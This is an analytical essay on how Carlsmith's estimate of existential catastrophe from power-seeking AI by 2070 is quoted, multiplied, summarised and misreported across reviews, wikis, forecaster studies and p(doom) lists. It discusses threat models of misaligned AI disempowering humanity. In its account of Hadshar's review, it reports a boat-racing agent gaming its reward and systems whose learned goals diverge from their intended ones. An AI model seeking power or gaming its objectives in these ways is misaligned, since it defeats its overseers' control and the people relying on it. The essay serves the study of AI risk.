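| Reviewer | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment hard | 4. Major damage | 5. Loss of power | 6. Catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | >77% |
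| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| *Carlsmith* | *65%* | *80%* | *40%* | *65%* | *40%* | *95%* | *5%* |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
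| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | >99% | 50% | none given | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | <0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Seven of the twelve reviewers gave estimates lower than Carlsmith's 5%, and the reviewers' median was a little under 3%. The forum thread gives a different impression, because the most prominent objection there was that 5% was too low. Neither group is a representative sample of experts, since the forum commenters were self-selected and Open Philanthropy picked the reviewers.

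Carlsmith's own summary table lists these totals, with his 5% for reference, in a column headed "p(doom by 2070)". So he did label the 5% a p(doom), but he gave the date in the heading and the six premises in the same row.

The philosopher David Thorstad nearly agreed with the most pessimistic reviewers about timing. He gave a 75% probability to APS systems becoming feasible, while Kokotajlo gave 77% and Soares 85%. Thorstad and Kokotajlo also both gave 98% to the last premise. Yet multiplying each reviewer's premise probabilities together gives results that differ by a factor of about two million between the two, mostly because of two premises. Kokotajlo's probability that aligned systems would be harder to build than misaligned ones is 750 times Thorstad's, and his probability that the damage grows into permanent disempowerment is 190 times Thorstad's. Thorstad wanted more argument for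 the claim that AI systems would seek power, and he doubted that humanity would lose power permanently.

Reviewers could also reach the same total for different reasons. David Wallace, a philosopher, and the anonymous software engineer both put the overall risk at 2%. Wallace thought APS systems were unlikely by 2070, but his other credences imply about a 17% chance of disempowerment if they become feasible. The engineer was 90% sure the systems would be feasible but expected early failures to teach people enough to prevent major damage, which implies about a 2.5% chance of catastrophe if they are. News that APS systems were about to arrive should therefore raise Wallace's estimate far more than the engineer's.

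Ben Garfinkel, who studied arguments about AI risk, described himself as only "somewhat more" optimistic than Carlsmith, but his total is about a thirteenth of Carlsmith's. Each of his six credences is at least a third of Carlsmith's, but five are lower and the differences multiply. Garfinkel also found it hard to say what counted as permanent disempowerment. He asked about a world run by digital copies of human minds, and Carlsmith agreed that a peaceful, gradual handover to them could be an edge case. Some of the spread in the fifth column may come from reviewers picturing different events.

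### Whether multiplying premises lowers the total

Bensinger and Soares both suspected that the 5% was a product of what they called the multiple-stage fallacy. If someone divides a prediction into *n* steps and gives each a probability near 50% to sound reasonably uncertain, the product will be near 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Soares noticed that Carlsmith's 5% was close to the geometric mean of these two figures, and worried that it mostly reflected the format. His example of the mistake was the forecaster Nate Silver, who had broken Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into stages.

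Soares's remedy is to let the later probabilities become extreme. If the first few steps of a story come true, whatever caused them is probably still present, so the remaining steps should look much more likely than they did beforehand. But people find it hard to imagine already knowing that the earlier steps happened.

Carlsmith had acknowledged this problem in the report, but he replied that using very few premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many things have to go right. A bias in one method also doesn't show that another method is better. In his answer to Soares, he gave the example of predicting that you will win the lottery and, shortly afterward, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. This prediction requires several unlikely things, and stating it as one event would not make it likelier. He thought that arguments have a true number of separate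 conditions and that the skill lies in finding it.

In a similar exchange in the forum thread, Ben Pace, another commenter, said he could not think of a six-step argument with a probability on each step that had produced a great insight. Gregory Lewis answered that good forecasters often break questions into steps, though he had never used more than four himself. He said this helps because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. Lewis added that listing several plausible routes to an event can mislead in the other direction, by making the event seem nearly certain.

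Soares showed how much the estimate depends on whether doom or survival is treated as the outcome that needs several conditions to hold. In his example, humanity survives only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously. Credences of 50%, 75% and 60% in these conditions give a 22.5% chance of survival and a 77.5% chance of doom. These were not his real numbers, but they are as moderate as Carlsmith's. Carlsmith objected that survival doesn't strictly need all three conditions. For instance, the calculation gives no weight to the possibility that people survive with less than twenty years to prepare.

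Lifland, a forecaster, made a related complaint about the report's framing. He wrote that players of a strategy board game think about how to reach a position from which they can expect to win, whereas the report focuses on how a catastrophe might happen. This leads readers to picture one dangerous system and ask whether it would succeed, but safety requires a lasting situation in which nobody deploys such a system. If ten developers each had an independent 90% chance of holding back, there would be only a 35% chance that all ten did. Lifland thought that readers underrate this problem and so put the probability of catastrophe too low. Carlsmith agreed that the report could discuss the need for such a situation more, but thought that estimating the chance of a good future would bring in too much else, such as human misuse of AI and risks unrelated to AI.

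Carlsmith had predicted in May 2021 that people who disagreed strongly with his total would disagree with his credences in the premises, rather than accept those and reject the multiplication. The reviews mostly fit this prediction. Kokotajlo's six credences multiply to 44%, which accounts for most of the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Kokotajlo's total of 65%. Soares's six multiply to 69%. Kokotajlo and Soares both raised the multiple-stage fallacy, and they are the only reviewers whose totals are well above their products. But the reviews can't rule out the bias this fallacy describes, because the format may already have lowered the reviewers' credences.

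A writer who quotes the 5% with its premises lets readers check them one by one, as Shah did, but also passes on Carlsmith's way of dividing the question. Readers who put in their own numbers may get a lower probability than if they had estimated it directly, and both Soares and Kokotajlo trusted their direct judgement over the product. So the writer should also say that the figure is a product of six estimates and that Carlsmith considered it a lower bound.

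## Summaries and machine-written pages

Readers can get Carlsmith's argument from a summary instead of reading 27,000 words. Some summaries are by people who worked through the premises themselves, as his reviewers had. Others are on websites that publish pages about research in bulk, and at least one of these sites uses language models to write them. The summaries mostly get the headline figure and the year 2070 right. They are less reliable on what the figure covers, why it changed and who gave which estimate.

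### Summaries by people

One summary on the Effective Altruism Forum began as a project for a course on machine-learning safety. Its opening puts the chance that advanced AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 at roughly 5%, and adds that Carlsmith raised this to more than 10% a year later. The date and the revision are correct, but "advanced AI" is too broad. It would include a catastrophe in which AI gives a dictator permanent control, and Carlsmith excluded such cases. The rest of the summary is about power-seeking, so the opening could mislead mainly when it is quoted alone.

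The summary covers all six premises but replaces Carlsmith's credences with its author's own estimates of 75%, 90%, 55%, 85%, 50% and 90%, which multiply to about 14%. Each is within 20 percentage points of Carlsmith's, yet the total is nearly three times his. The author clearly labels each one "my estimate", and Carlsmith hoped readers would give their own numbers. But a hurried reader comes away with three totals (5%, more than 10% and 14%) and a set of premise estimates that matches only the 14%.

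The author also ran a small simulation that drew six random probabilities between 10% and 90%, multiplied them, and repeated this 100,000 times. Most of the products were below 5%, and the average was between 1% and 2%. The chart of the results is titled "Probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070", but the simulation used no information about AI. The products are low because each multiplies six numbers that average 50%, which illustrates the multiple-stage fallacy that Soares and Bensinger had worried about. A reader could easily mistake the result for evidence that the risk is low.

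Riley Harris's 2023 summary of the shorter version describes the event more carefully, with a note explaining that disempowerment could be an existential catastrophe whether or not everyone dies. Harris also adds some support for the first premise, which Carlsmith had barely argued for in 2021. This includes a draft report by Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra, who thought AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution was more likely than not by 2065, and surveys in which experts' answers for 2066 ranged from 3% to more than 50%, depending on the wording of the question. Harris gives the "greater than 10%" total but not the earlier 5%. The summary gives no credences for the premises, and neither does the conclusion of the shorter version.

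*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) reproduced all six of Carlsmith's premises in an appendix, including "By 2070" and the trillion-dollar threshold, but left out his credences and overall estimate. Hadshar wrote the review for the research group AI Impacts to find out what evidence there was for the argument, and so matched the premises to claims that researchers could investigate.

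The third premise, on the difficulty of alignment, became two such claims. One is that AI systems will satisfy the letter of their instructions but not the intent. Hadshar found strong evidence that this happens. For example, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. Instead of finishing the race, the program learned to circle and collect points, crashing repeatedly. The other claim is that systems will learn goals that match the intended ones in training and diverge from them later. The evidence for that was thinner, and all of it came from demonstrations. For power-seeking itself, Hadshar found strong theoretical arguments but, as of 2023, no convincing real-world examples.

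Hadshar's claims omit Carlsmith's second premise, on incentives, and replace 2070 with "the not-too-distant future". Hadshar also interviewed six researchers who work on existential risk from AI, and acknowledged that none of them were sceptics.

Hadshar judged the evidence "concerning but inconclusive". The review is more useful than Carlsmith's 40% for evaluating the third premise, because it describes experiments that readers can look up. Nobody can turn it into a p(doom), either. However, a reader who thinks the risk is 1% and one who thinks it is 50% could both accept Hadshar's verdict, and Carlsmith gave numbers to avoid that ambiguity.

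### The retitled paper

The account aimodels-fyi summarised Carlsmith's report on DEV Community, a blogging site for programmers, in a post titled "AI Power-Seeking Risk: A >10% Chance of Existential Catastrophe by 2070?" The post presents this as the title of the research paper, but Carlsmith's title is "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?", which contains no number. Anyone who cites the paper from this post will get its title wrong. The post includes no statement of whether a person or a program wrote it.

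The invented title is a fairly good headline. It includes the cause, the event, the date and the newer figure with its "more than" sign, which is more detail than most people give when they quote a p(doom). The body, also mostly accurate, gives the 5% and the later increase, and lists the six premises in order.

The plain-English section of the aimodels-fyi post mistakenly says that Carlsmith assigns rough probabilities to the premises and gets more than 10%. The six probabilities he published multiply to 5.1%. The post leaves them out, so readers can't find the mistake by multiplying them.

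The error probably comes from relying on the abstract, which contains everything the post reports about the argument. The abstract mentions the credences, the 5% and the increase within a few lines but doesn't give the values of the credences, so it is easy to confuse the three. The post also suggests that Carlsmith could have explored other timelines, which he does briefly in the eighth chapter.

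### The Longterm Wiki page

Longterm Wiki's *Carlsmith's Six-Premise Argument* is the most detailed of these retellings and the least reliable. Longterm Wiki is a reference site on AI risk and related subjects, and its creator says language models write all of it. The creator also warns that a percentage without a citation may well be the model's guess. The page was last edited on 28 January 2026.

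Much of the page is correct. It lists Carlsmith's six credences in the correct order, treats each as conditional on the ones before, and presents their product as a risk from power-seeking AI by 2070. Its overall range of 0.1% to 40% matches his sensitivity test. It also explains that the breakdown lets critics identify which premise they reject. It makes a minor error in giving the product as 5.2% instead of 5.1%.

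The page wrongly dates the revision to "more than 10%" to 2023 and wrongly attributes it to faster-than-expected progress in AI capabilities, which implies that the original 5% estimate was sound when Carlsmith made it. He revised the estimate in May 2022 and later explained the change largely as correcting a number that had been too low from the start.

A column headed "Carlsmith (2023 Update)" gives new credences for the premises: about 75%, 80%, 45%, 70%, 45% and 95%. Carlsmith published no such credences. His note didn't say which premise he had changed his mind about, and the numbers are plausible, so a reader could take them as the answer. But they multiply to 8.1%, while the total at the foot of the column is more than 10%.

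The page also gives a range for each of the 2021 credences, such as 15% to 70% for the third premise. Carlsmith's chapter on probabilities has no ranges for individual premises. The low ends of the page's ranges multiply to about 0.16% and the high ends to about 34%, close enough to his overall range that a reader could mistake the page's ranges for the values behind it.

The page also changes the argument in places. It defines an "advanced" system as one that outperforms humans at most cognitive tasks, whereas Carlsmith required only that it outperform them at some set of tasks that bring real power. The page's definition is harder to meet, so his 65% estimate for the first premise does not apply to it.

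The page also accepts the objection that the premises aren't independent and concludes that the multiplication is "illustrative, not rigorous". But the multiplication doesn't require independence, because each credence is conditional on the earlier premises.

A passage on sensitivity singles out the third premise, on the difficulty of alignment, and the fourth, on major damage. It claims that shifting them by 15 to 20 percentage points can change the total by a factor of three to five. Lowering the third premise from 40% to 20% halves the total, and lowering the fourth from 65% to 45% cuts it by about a third. Doing both reduces it by a factor of 2.9. The fifth premise, on humanity's loss of power, also starts at 40%, so changing it affects the total as much as changing the third by the same amount.

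### The superforecasters' numbers

The page's most misleading errors concern a study of superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events. Carlsmith described it in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). The forecasting company Good Judgment gave superforecasters nearly the same questionnaire that Open Philanthropy's reviewers had answered. Twenty-one forecasters, about half with expertise in AI, first answered alone in 2022. They then challenged each other's views on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined in. Everyone could make final changes in May 2023.

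The table compares their final medians with Carlsmith's 2021 credences and with the figures that Longterm Wiki attributes to them.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 | Longterm Wiki's figures for the superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 80% | 55% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 78% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder | 40% | 58% | 25% |
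| 4. Major damage | 65% | 25% | 35% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% | 25% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 85% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Stated total | about 5% | 1% | about 0.4%, or 0.4% to 1% |

None of the wiki's six figures is correct, and they don't match the first-round medians either (67.5%, 85%, 50%, 30%, 13.5% and 76.5%). The creator's warning about uncited percentages doesn't help, because the page cites Carlsmith's post as the source. Multiplying the figures wouldn't reveal the errors, because their product, 0.8%, is closer to the superforecasters' stated 1% than the product of the real medians is.

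The wiki has the direction of the disagreement on the first three premises backwards. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about alignment, at 58% to his 40%, but according to the page they were more optimistic, and this was the largest source of disagreement. The superforecasters' medians imply a 42% chance that the first three premises all hold, twice his 21%, and about a 10% chance that misaligned AI does more than a trillion dollars of damage, not far below his 13.5%.

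Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree mostly about what happens after that. Given damage on that scale, Carlsmith's credences imply a 38% chance of existential catastrophe, and the superforecasters' medians imply 2%. The page recommends settling the dispute with evidence about alignment difficulty and power-seeking. But evidence that alignment is hard would do little to reduce the disagreement, because the superforecasters already rated that premise more likely than Carlsmith did. They doubted that a very damaging failure would grow into a permanent loss of control.

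The wiki also says that few people contest the sixth premise, but the superforecasters were more divided on it than on any other. Of the 20 who gave a clear number for it in the first round, nine put it at 95% or more and seven at 20% or less. Carlsmith considered the premise largely a question of ethics, on which he saw less reason to defer to forecasters.

The superforecasters' overall 1% is five times the product of their medians. Medians for separate questions need not multiply to the median total, and some forecasters didn't treat their total as a product. One gave six credences that multiply to 0.4% but a total of 15%. The group also answered a separate question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. If AGI exists by 2070, they put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2200 from losing control of it at 6%. Someone quoting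 "the superforecasters' p(doom)" could therefore give 1% or 6%, depending on the question.

Carlsmith compared the group's 1% with his original 5%, since that was the only total he had broken down by premise. By then his estimate was more than 10%, over ten times the group's. He lowered it somewhat in response, without giving a new number. The written arguments had not changed his mind much, he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions decades away, and he already knew that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was.

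He also cited a separate exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, as evidence that superforecasters tend to give lower estimates even after engaging with the arguments in some depth. A commenter who had taken part disagreed, recalling that their group had hardly argued at all.

A machine-written summary in the wiki page's metadata repeats the false comparison on alignment, 40% against 25%, and lists it among the largest disagreements. Another copy of *Carlsmith's Six-Premise Argument*, at a different web address, has the same wrong product, 5.2%, and the same wrong revision date, 2023. A reader who finds both copies could mistake them for independent sources.

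## Tables and lists of personal estimates

A table of personal estimates usually gives each person a single line, which leaves less room than a summary has for a definition and a date. Carlsmith appears in several tables compiled by people who study existential risk, but not in the two best-known public lists, Wikipedia's table of p(doom) values and a list kept by the campaign group PauseAI.

### Aird's database

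The oldest of these compilations is *Database of existential risk estimates* (MichaelA, 2020), which the researcher Michael Aird announced under his forum name a year before Carlsmith's report. Aird worried that many people had based major decisions partly on one informal survey from 2008, which may have had only 13 participants. He expected people to start relying on the philosopher Toby Ord's new estimates in the same way. He collected every estimate he could find, hoping to "throw anchors in many directions" so that no single number would dominate.

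A May 2020 version of Aird (2020) had a column for what each person was estimating and another for notes. One note records that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called his own 10% "kind of a random number". A separate sheet listed estimates that assumed an earlier event, such as a nuclear war.

Aird also converted some estimates of total existential risk into a figure for a century by assuming the same risk every year, but he did not do this for AI. The same method would turn Carlsmith's 5% over 49 years into about 10% over a century, which matches Ord's figure for unaligned AI. But a constant yearly risk doesn't fit Carlsmith's view well, because he saw no danger until APS systems exist and thought they might not be feasible even by 2070.

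In 2021, Aird compared about 15 earlier estimates, including Carlsmith's, with a new survey by Rob Bensinger of 44 people working on long-term AI issues. Their median estimate was 30% for the risk from AI systems that don't do what the people deploying them want. Aird noted that this was well above Carlsmith's 5%, but that Carlsmith considered only one type of scenario and only the years before 2070.

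The deadline makes a large difference. In another survey, 75 researchers estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. Their median was 10% for a catastrophe at any time and 5% for one within the next 50 years. The 50-year limit is close to Carlsmith's deadline, although the question also covered misuse of AI. His 5% looks typical beside those answers but unusually low beside Bensinger's survey, which set no deadline.

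Aird was surprised that Bensinger's survey produced much higher estimates than most published ones. Bensinger suggested that people may withhold high estimates in public because calling a risk likely makes them sound like cranks, while calling it small but worrying sounds sober and scientific. If so, any table of named people's estimates will understate how likely researchers think the risk is. Aird pointed out, however, that three earlier anonymous surveys had also produced lower estimates than Bensinger's.

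In the version of the database last updated in May 2023, Aird warns that the estimates are unlikely to be very independent, because many of the people had seen each other's numbers. Copying the database can also remove detail. A data file made from it, *xrisk questions*, records an estimate of 0.3–0.4% a year as a probability of 0.0035, the midpoint. The file keeps the range in a text field, but a program that sorts or averages the estimates will use the midpoint. Carlsmith's "more than 10%" has no obvious midpoint, so anyone who adds it to such a file must either enter 10% or make up a number.

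### AI Impacts' sortable column

AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk* draws heavily on Aird's database. The page, last edited in December 2023 and marked as an early draft, lists 25 estimates from 15 people. Two are Carlsmith's, 0.05 for 2021 and "0.1+ (Greater than 10%)" for 2022, and the 2022 estimate is marked as his most recent.

Both rows describe the event as existential catastrophe by 2070 from "advanced, planning, strategic AI". This wording keeps the outcome and the date but omits misaligned power-seeking as the cause.

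Below the table, AI Impacts lists the six premises with their credences, each marked as conditional on the earlier ones, and warns that these credences don't reflect Carlsmith's latest estimate. Readers who get that far can see that the six credences don't multiply to more than 10%.

Readers can also sort the table by probability. Here are three of its rows in ascending order.

| Person | Probability | What the person estimated |
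|---|---|---|
| Scott Aaronson, 2023 | 0.02 | That the race to build generative AI plays a central causal role in human extinction |
| Joe Carlsmith, 2021 | 0.05 | Existential catastrophe by 2070 from advanced, planning, strategic AI |
| Toby Ord, 2020 | 0.2 | That humanity does not survive in charge of its future, if something more intelligent than people is created this century |

The numbers aren't enough to establish that Aaronson, a computer scientist, was the least worried and Ord the most, although the order of the table suggests it. Aaronson's 2% covers only extinction, which a person can consider much less likely than a permanent loss of control. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, who is also in the table, later gave a p(doom) of 20% to 30% but put extinction below 5%. But Aaronson set no deadline, and his wording would include a war between people in which AI was a central cause. His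 event is narrower than Carlsmith's in one way and broader in two, so either of them could have been more worried.

Ord's 20% assumes that somebody builds an AI more intelligent than people. Carlsmith's figure is 7.9% on the similar assumption that APS systems become feasible, which narrows the gap between the two estimates from a factor of four to about two and a half. The remaining gap may partly reflect the different periods they cover. If such an AI arrived in 2080 and caused a catastrophe, it would count towards Ord's estimate but not Carlsmith's.

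Sorting also puts different kinds of estimates next to each other. Christiano's 2019 figure and Ord's estimate of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 are both 0.1, and Carlsmith's "0.1+" comes just after them. But Christiano's figure is how much he expected alignment failures to reduce the value of the future, not a probability of catastrophe. A 10% chance of losing everything would give 0.1, and so would a 20% chance of losing half.

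Carlsmith in 2022 was more worried about unaligned AI than Ord had been in 2020, although the column makes their estimates look almost equal. Readers can see this only from the definitions, because Carlsmith's estimate covers the period to 2070 and Ord's the period to 2120. Any catastrophe by 2070 is also a catastrophe by 2120, so Carlsmith's probability for the longer period must also be above 10%.

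The table's entries for some other people who used Carlsmith's premises are less careful. Soares's estimate appears as 0.77, without the "more than" in Carlsmith's list of reviews. The row marked as Shah's most recent estimate gives 5%, from 2020, so the 4% he reached with Carlsmith's premises in December 2021 is missing. Lifland's row gives 35% for a misaligned takeover this century, a different event from the one he put at 30% in his review.

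Alongside Carlsmith's premises, AI Impacts lists a breakdown by Wildeford, who divided the century's possible outcomes into 13 scenarios. The probabilities of the bad scenarios involving AI add up to about 25%, though the table gives a later total of 22%. Of the 25 points, about 14 are for rogue AI systems, 7 are for the abuse of animals or digital minds, and about 4 are for people who use AI to take over the world. Because Wildeford published the breakdown, readers can separate out the 14 points, which are the only ones that resemble what Carlsmith was estimating, though they cover the period to 2100.

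### Two figures in one table

The Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar listed Carlsmith twice in a table of results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They gave Carlsmith's estimate as about 14% for catastrophic risk, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and 5% for extinction risk, defined as a population below 5,000.

The 14% is the product of the probabilities Carlsmith gave his first four premises, which a footnote lists. His fourth premise concerns a trillion dollars of damage, while the tournament's event was the death of a tenth of humanity. Covid-19 did far more than a trillion dollars of damage but killed far less than a tenth of humanity, so his probability for the tournament's event may have been well below 14%.

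Carlsmith's 5% does not belong under extinction either, because it includes futures in which billions of people survive but are disempowered. Another footnote gives his definition, but a reader who skips it will compare his 5% with the tournament's medians for extinction by 2100, which were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Some of the apparent disagreement between these figures comes from their different definitions.

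The same part of the table seems to contain a copying error. It lists an estimate by James Fodor, a critic of Ord's numbers, as 0.0005%. Aird recorded it as 0.05%, and AI Impacts as 0.0005, which is the same number written as a fraction. Somebody seems to have added a percent sign to the fraction, making the estimate a hundred times too low.

The tournament's background documents mentioned Ord's 10% and Carlsmith's estimate. One participant, who put extinction risk from AI at 22%, suspected that many others saw these figures as the "doomer" position and didn't want to go higher. That may have lowered the estimates of some of the more worried forecasters, but it can't easily explain the superforecasters' median, which was less than a tenth of Carlsmith's 5%.

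### Wikipedia and PauseAI

On 5 December 2026, the table in Wikipedia's article on p(doom) listed 39 people, but not Carlsmith. It had columns for name, picture, p(doom), date and notes, but the notes only described who each person was. Footnotes explained what some of the estimates referred to.

The entry for Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, is ">10%", which according to the footnote is his estimate of the probability of human extinction within the next decade. If an editor added Carlsmith's 2022 figure, the entry would look the same, even though his estimate was for existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070.

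Other entries are further from what the person said. Wikipedia gives Holden Karnofsky's p(doom) as 10–90%. The source is a 2022 post about what might happen if transformative AI arrived very soon, in which Karnofsky said he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover under 10% or over 90%. He was describing which views he considered overconfident. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is listed at ">0%" because he called the risk "big enough to take seriously". Christiano is listed at 50%, five times his figure in the AI Impacts table. The 50% is his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity will have irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI.

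PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* also omits Carlsmith, both in a version from November 2024 and in a copy from May 2026. The newer list reverses the older one's lowest-to-highest order and includes other dangers among the people. Ten trigger pulls of Russian roulette come just below Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, and a gunshot wound to the chest comes between Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander.

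These comparisons may help readers who find percentages hard to interpret. In Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers, one pull has a 17% chance of killing the player, and ten pulls have an 84% chance if the player spins the cylinder each time. Those odds follow from the number of chambers, whereas the figures beside people's names are credences. The comparisons also have different conditions and periods. The gunshot figure applies only to people who have already been shot, and the figures for BASE jumping and shark attacks each cover one year. PauseAI acknowledges that many of the people gave no time horizon, which it says makes comparing "a bit difficult". Carlsmith's "more than 10%" would be hard to place even with its date, since it could be below or above the 17% chance from a single trigger pull.

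Simon Fraser University's chart *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* groups people by whether they think external controls on AI are sufficient, rather than ranking them by their estimates alone. It also marks those who lead or co-founded companies building the most advanced systems. This helps readers see some of the reasons people disagree, though much less than six separate credences would.

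The table compares the five compilations that have the most bearing on Carlsmith's figure.

| Compilation | Carlsmith's figure | Where readers find the definition | What else it gives for each estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aird | 5%, by 2021 | A column | Notes and source |
| AI Impacts | 0.05 and 0.1+ | A column | Source, and whether it is the latest |
| Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar | About 14% and 5% | Footnotes and row headings | Deadline |
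| Wikipedia | None | Footnotes to some entries | Occupation, source and usually a date |
| PauseAI | None | A general note above the list | Occupation, source and occasional comments |

### Why the popular lists may omit Carlsmith

Neither Wikipedia nor PauseAI gives a reason for leaving Carlsmith out, so any explanation is inference. Timing may have played a part, since his two estimates were already one and two years old when p(doom) became popular in 2023. But Wikipedia includes older material, such as an estimate of 5–50% that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave in an online interview in May 2011. Wikipedia dates this estimate to May 2025, which is when an editor looked it up.

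Fame probably matters more, since both lists consist largely of company heads, leading scientists and well-known commentators, and Carlsmith is little known outside the field. The exceptions include Kokotajlo, who is on both lists, and Lifland and PauseAI's founder, who are on PauseAI's list.

The awkward form of Carlsmith's estimate is a weaker explanation, because Wikipedia's table includes many ranges and "more than" figures. It also gives two estimates for Geoffrey Hinton, 10–20% when he takes other people's views into account and over 50% when he doesn't.

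Carlsmith may be missing from Wikipedia's list, but not the others, mainly because the compilers used different sources. Aird, AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute all looked for research on existential risk, which would have led them to Carlsmith's report. Many of Wikipedia's sources are interviews, news stories and social media posts in which somebody states a p(doom) in a sentence or two, whereas Carlsmith's 5% comes from a long report that doesn't use the term. Or perhaps nobody has thought to add him.

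### Tallies with published reasoning

Some people publish the steps behind their p(doom), as Carlsmith did. In 2025 the blogger Liam Robins calculated a 2.76% chance that AI would doom humanity by 2040. He started from eleven possible reasons to reject the case for doom, collected by Liron Shapira, host of the show *Doom Debates*. They include claims that artificial general intelligence isn't coming soon and that researchers can solve alignment. Robins assigned probabilities to most of the eleven and combined these into a 30.63% chance of doom.

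Robins then multiplied this by 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters gave low estimates, and by 0.6 because AI developers and officials seemed unworried. These factors multiply to 0.09, so, as a commenter pointed out, the answer couldn't have exceeded 9%, whatever he had concluded about the eleven claims.

The calculation also contains a mistake. Robins called the three numbers Bayes factors but applied them to a probability, and a Bayes factor multiplies odds. A probability of 30.63% corresponds to odds of about 0.44 to 1. Multiplying these by 0.09 gives odds of about 0.04 to 1, or a probability of 3.8%. Readers can find and correct the mistake because Robins showed his working.

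A year later Robins raised his estimate to 17.42%. By then he gave his earlier total as 3.38%, from a starting figure of about 37.5%, so he seems to have revised the first tally after publishing it. The starting figure had now risen to 42.22%. He dropped the three factors, which he had come to see as a serious mistake, and took a weighted average with the superforecasters' median of 0.88%:

0.4 × 42.22% + 0.6 × 0.88% = 17.42%

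With the old factors, the new starting figure would have given only 3.8%, so nearly all of the increase came from the change of method, as Robins acknowledged. Nobody can make that calculation for Carlsmith's 2022 increase. Robins's average is also flawed because the superforecasters' 0.88% is an estimate of the chance that at least a tenth of humanity will die by 2050, which is not the same event as doom.

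Neither of Robins's tallies uses Carlsmith's six premises. Some of Shapira's claims cover similar ground, including when advanced AI will arrive and how hard alignment will be. But one is about whether people will enjoy peace after solving alignment. For that claim, Robins considered dictators who control AI, a danger that Carlsmith left out.

Other forecasters have worked more directly from the report. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turns Carlsmith's argument into an interactive probability model. Most members of Samotsvety Forecasting, a group with a strong forecasting record, had at least read the report before estimating AI risk. Their probabilities for artificial general intelligence within 20 years still ranged from 10% to 70%. Raising the probability of Carlsmith's first premise from 10% to 70% would multiply his total by seven if the other five credences stayed the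 same.

Even people looking for a table of estimates for each premise could miss one. In October 2022, Froolow was searching for other people's estimates of the steps between the invention of AI and a catastrophe, and asked in *Questions on databases of AI Risk estimates* whether Carlsmith's model was the only one that put a number on each step. Another forum user, Erich Grunewald, replied with a link to a spreadsheet of the credences Carlsmith's reviewers gave each premise. Froolow hadn't known that the spreadsheet existed.

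## News coverage, podcasts and campaigns

The press has rarely quoted Carlsmith's figures. A web search for news articles quoting the 5% estimate returned forum posts, summaries and wikis, but no news articles. A news search for his name and the probability of AI risk returned only one page about him, his own November 2025 post with the "double-digit" figure. These searches did not cover court filings, policy papers or campaign material, so his numbers may appear there. The campaign group PauseAI does not include him in its list of p(doom) values.

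The uses that do turn up come from the careers charity 80,000 Hours and from podcasts.

### 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours has published two long introductions to AI risk that draw on Carlsmith's report. The older one, Hilton's *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (2022), used Carlsmith's argument but apparently not his number. Hilton credited him with setting out the biggest issue, the risk of power-seeking by "strategically aware planning systems with advanced capabilities", which the report calls APS systems. The percentage in Hilton's summary was the charity's own guess, around 10% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI within the next 100 years. He based it on other people's estimates. He also thanked Carlsmith, among many others, for reviewing the article or commenting on it.

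A reader who knew where the argument came from could easily mistake the 10% in Hilton's article for Carlsmith's estimate. By August 2022, when the article came out, Carlsmith's estimate was more than 10%, and it was for a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, which is narrower than Hilton's event, a catastrophe caused by AI within 100 years. Anyone who accepts Carlsmith's figure must therefore give Hilton's event more than 10% as well, so 80,000 Hours was probably a little less worried than Carlsmith.

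*Summary of 80k's AI problem profile* condenses Hilton's article and keeps its argument about power-seeking, but leaves out Carlsmith's 5% estimate. For probabilities, it cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the chance of a catastrophe as severe as the death of all humans at 2% to 5%, a range that includes Carlsmith's figure.

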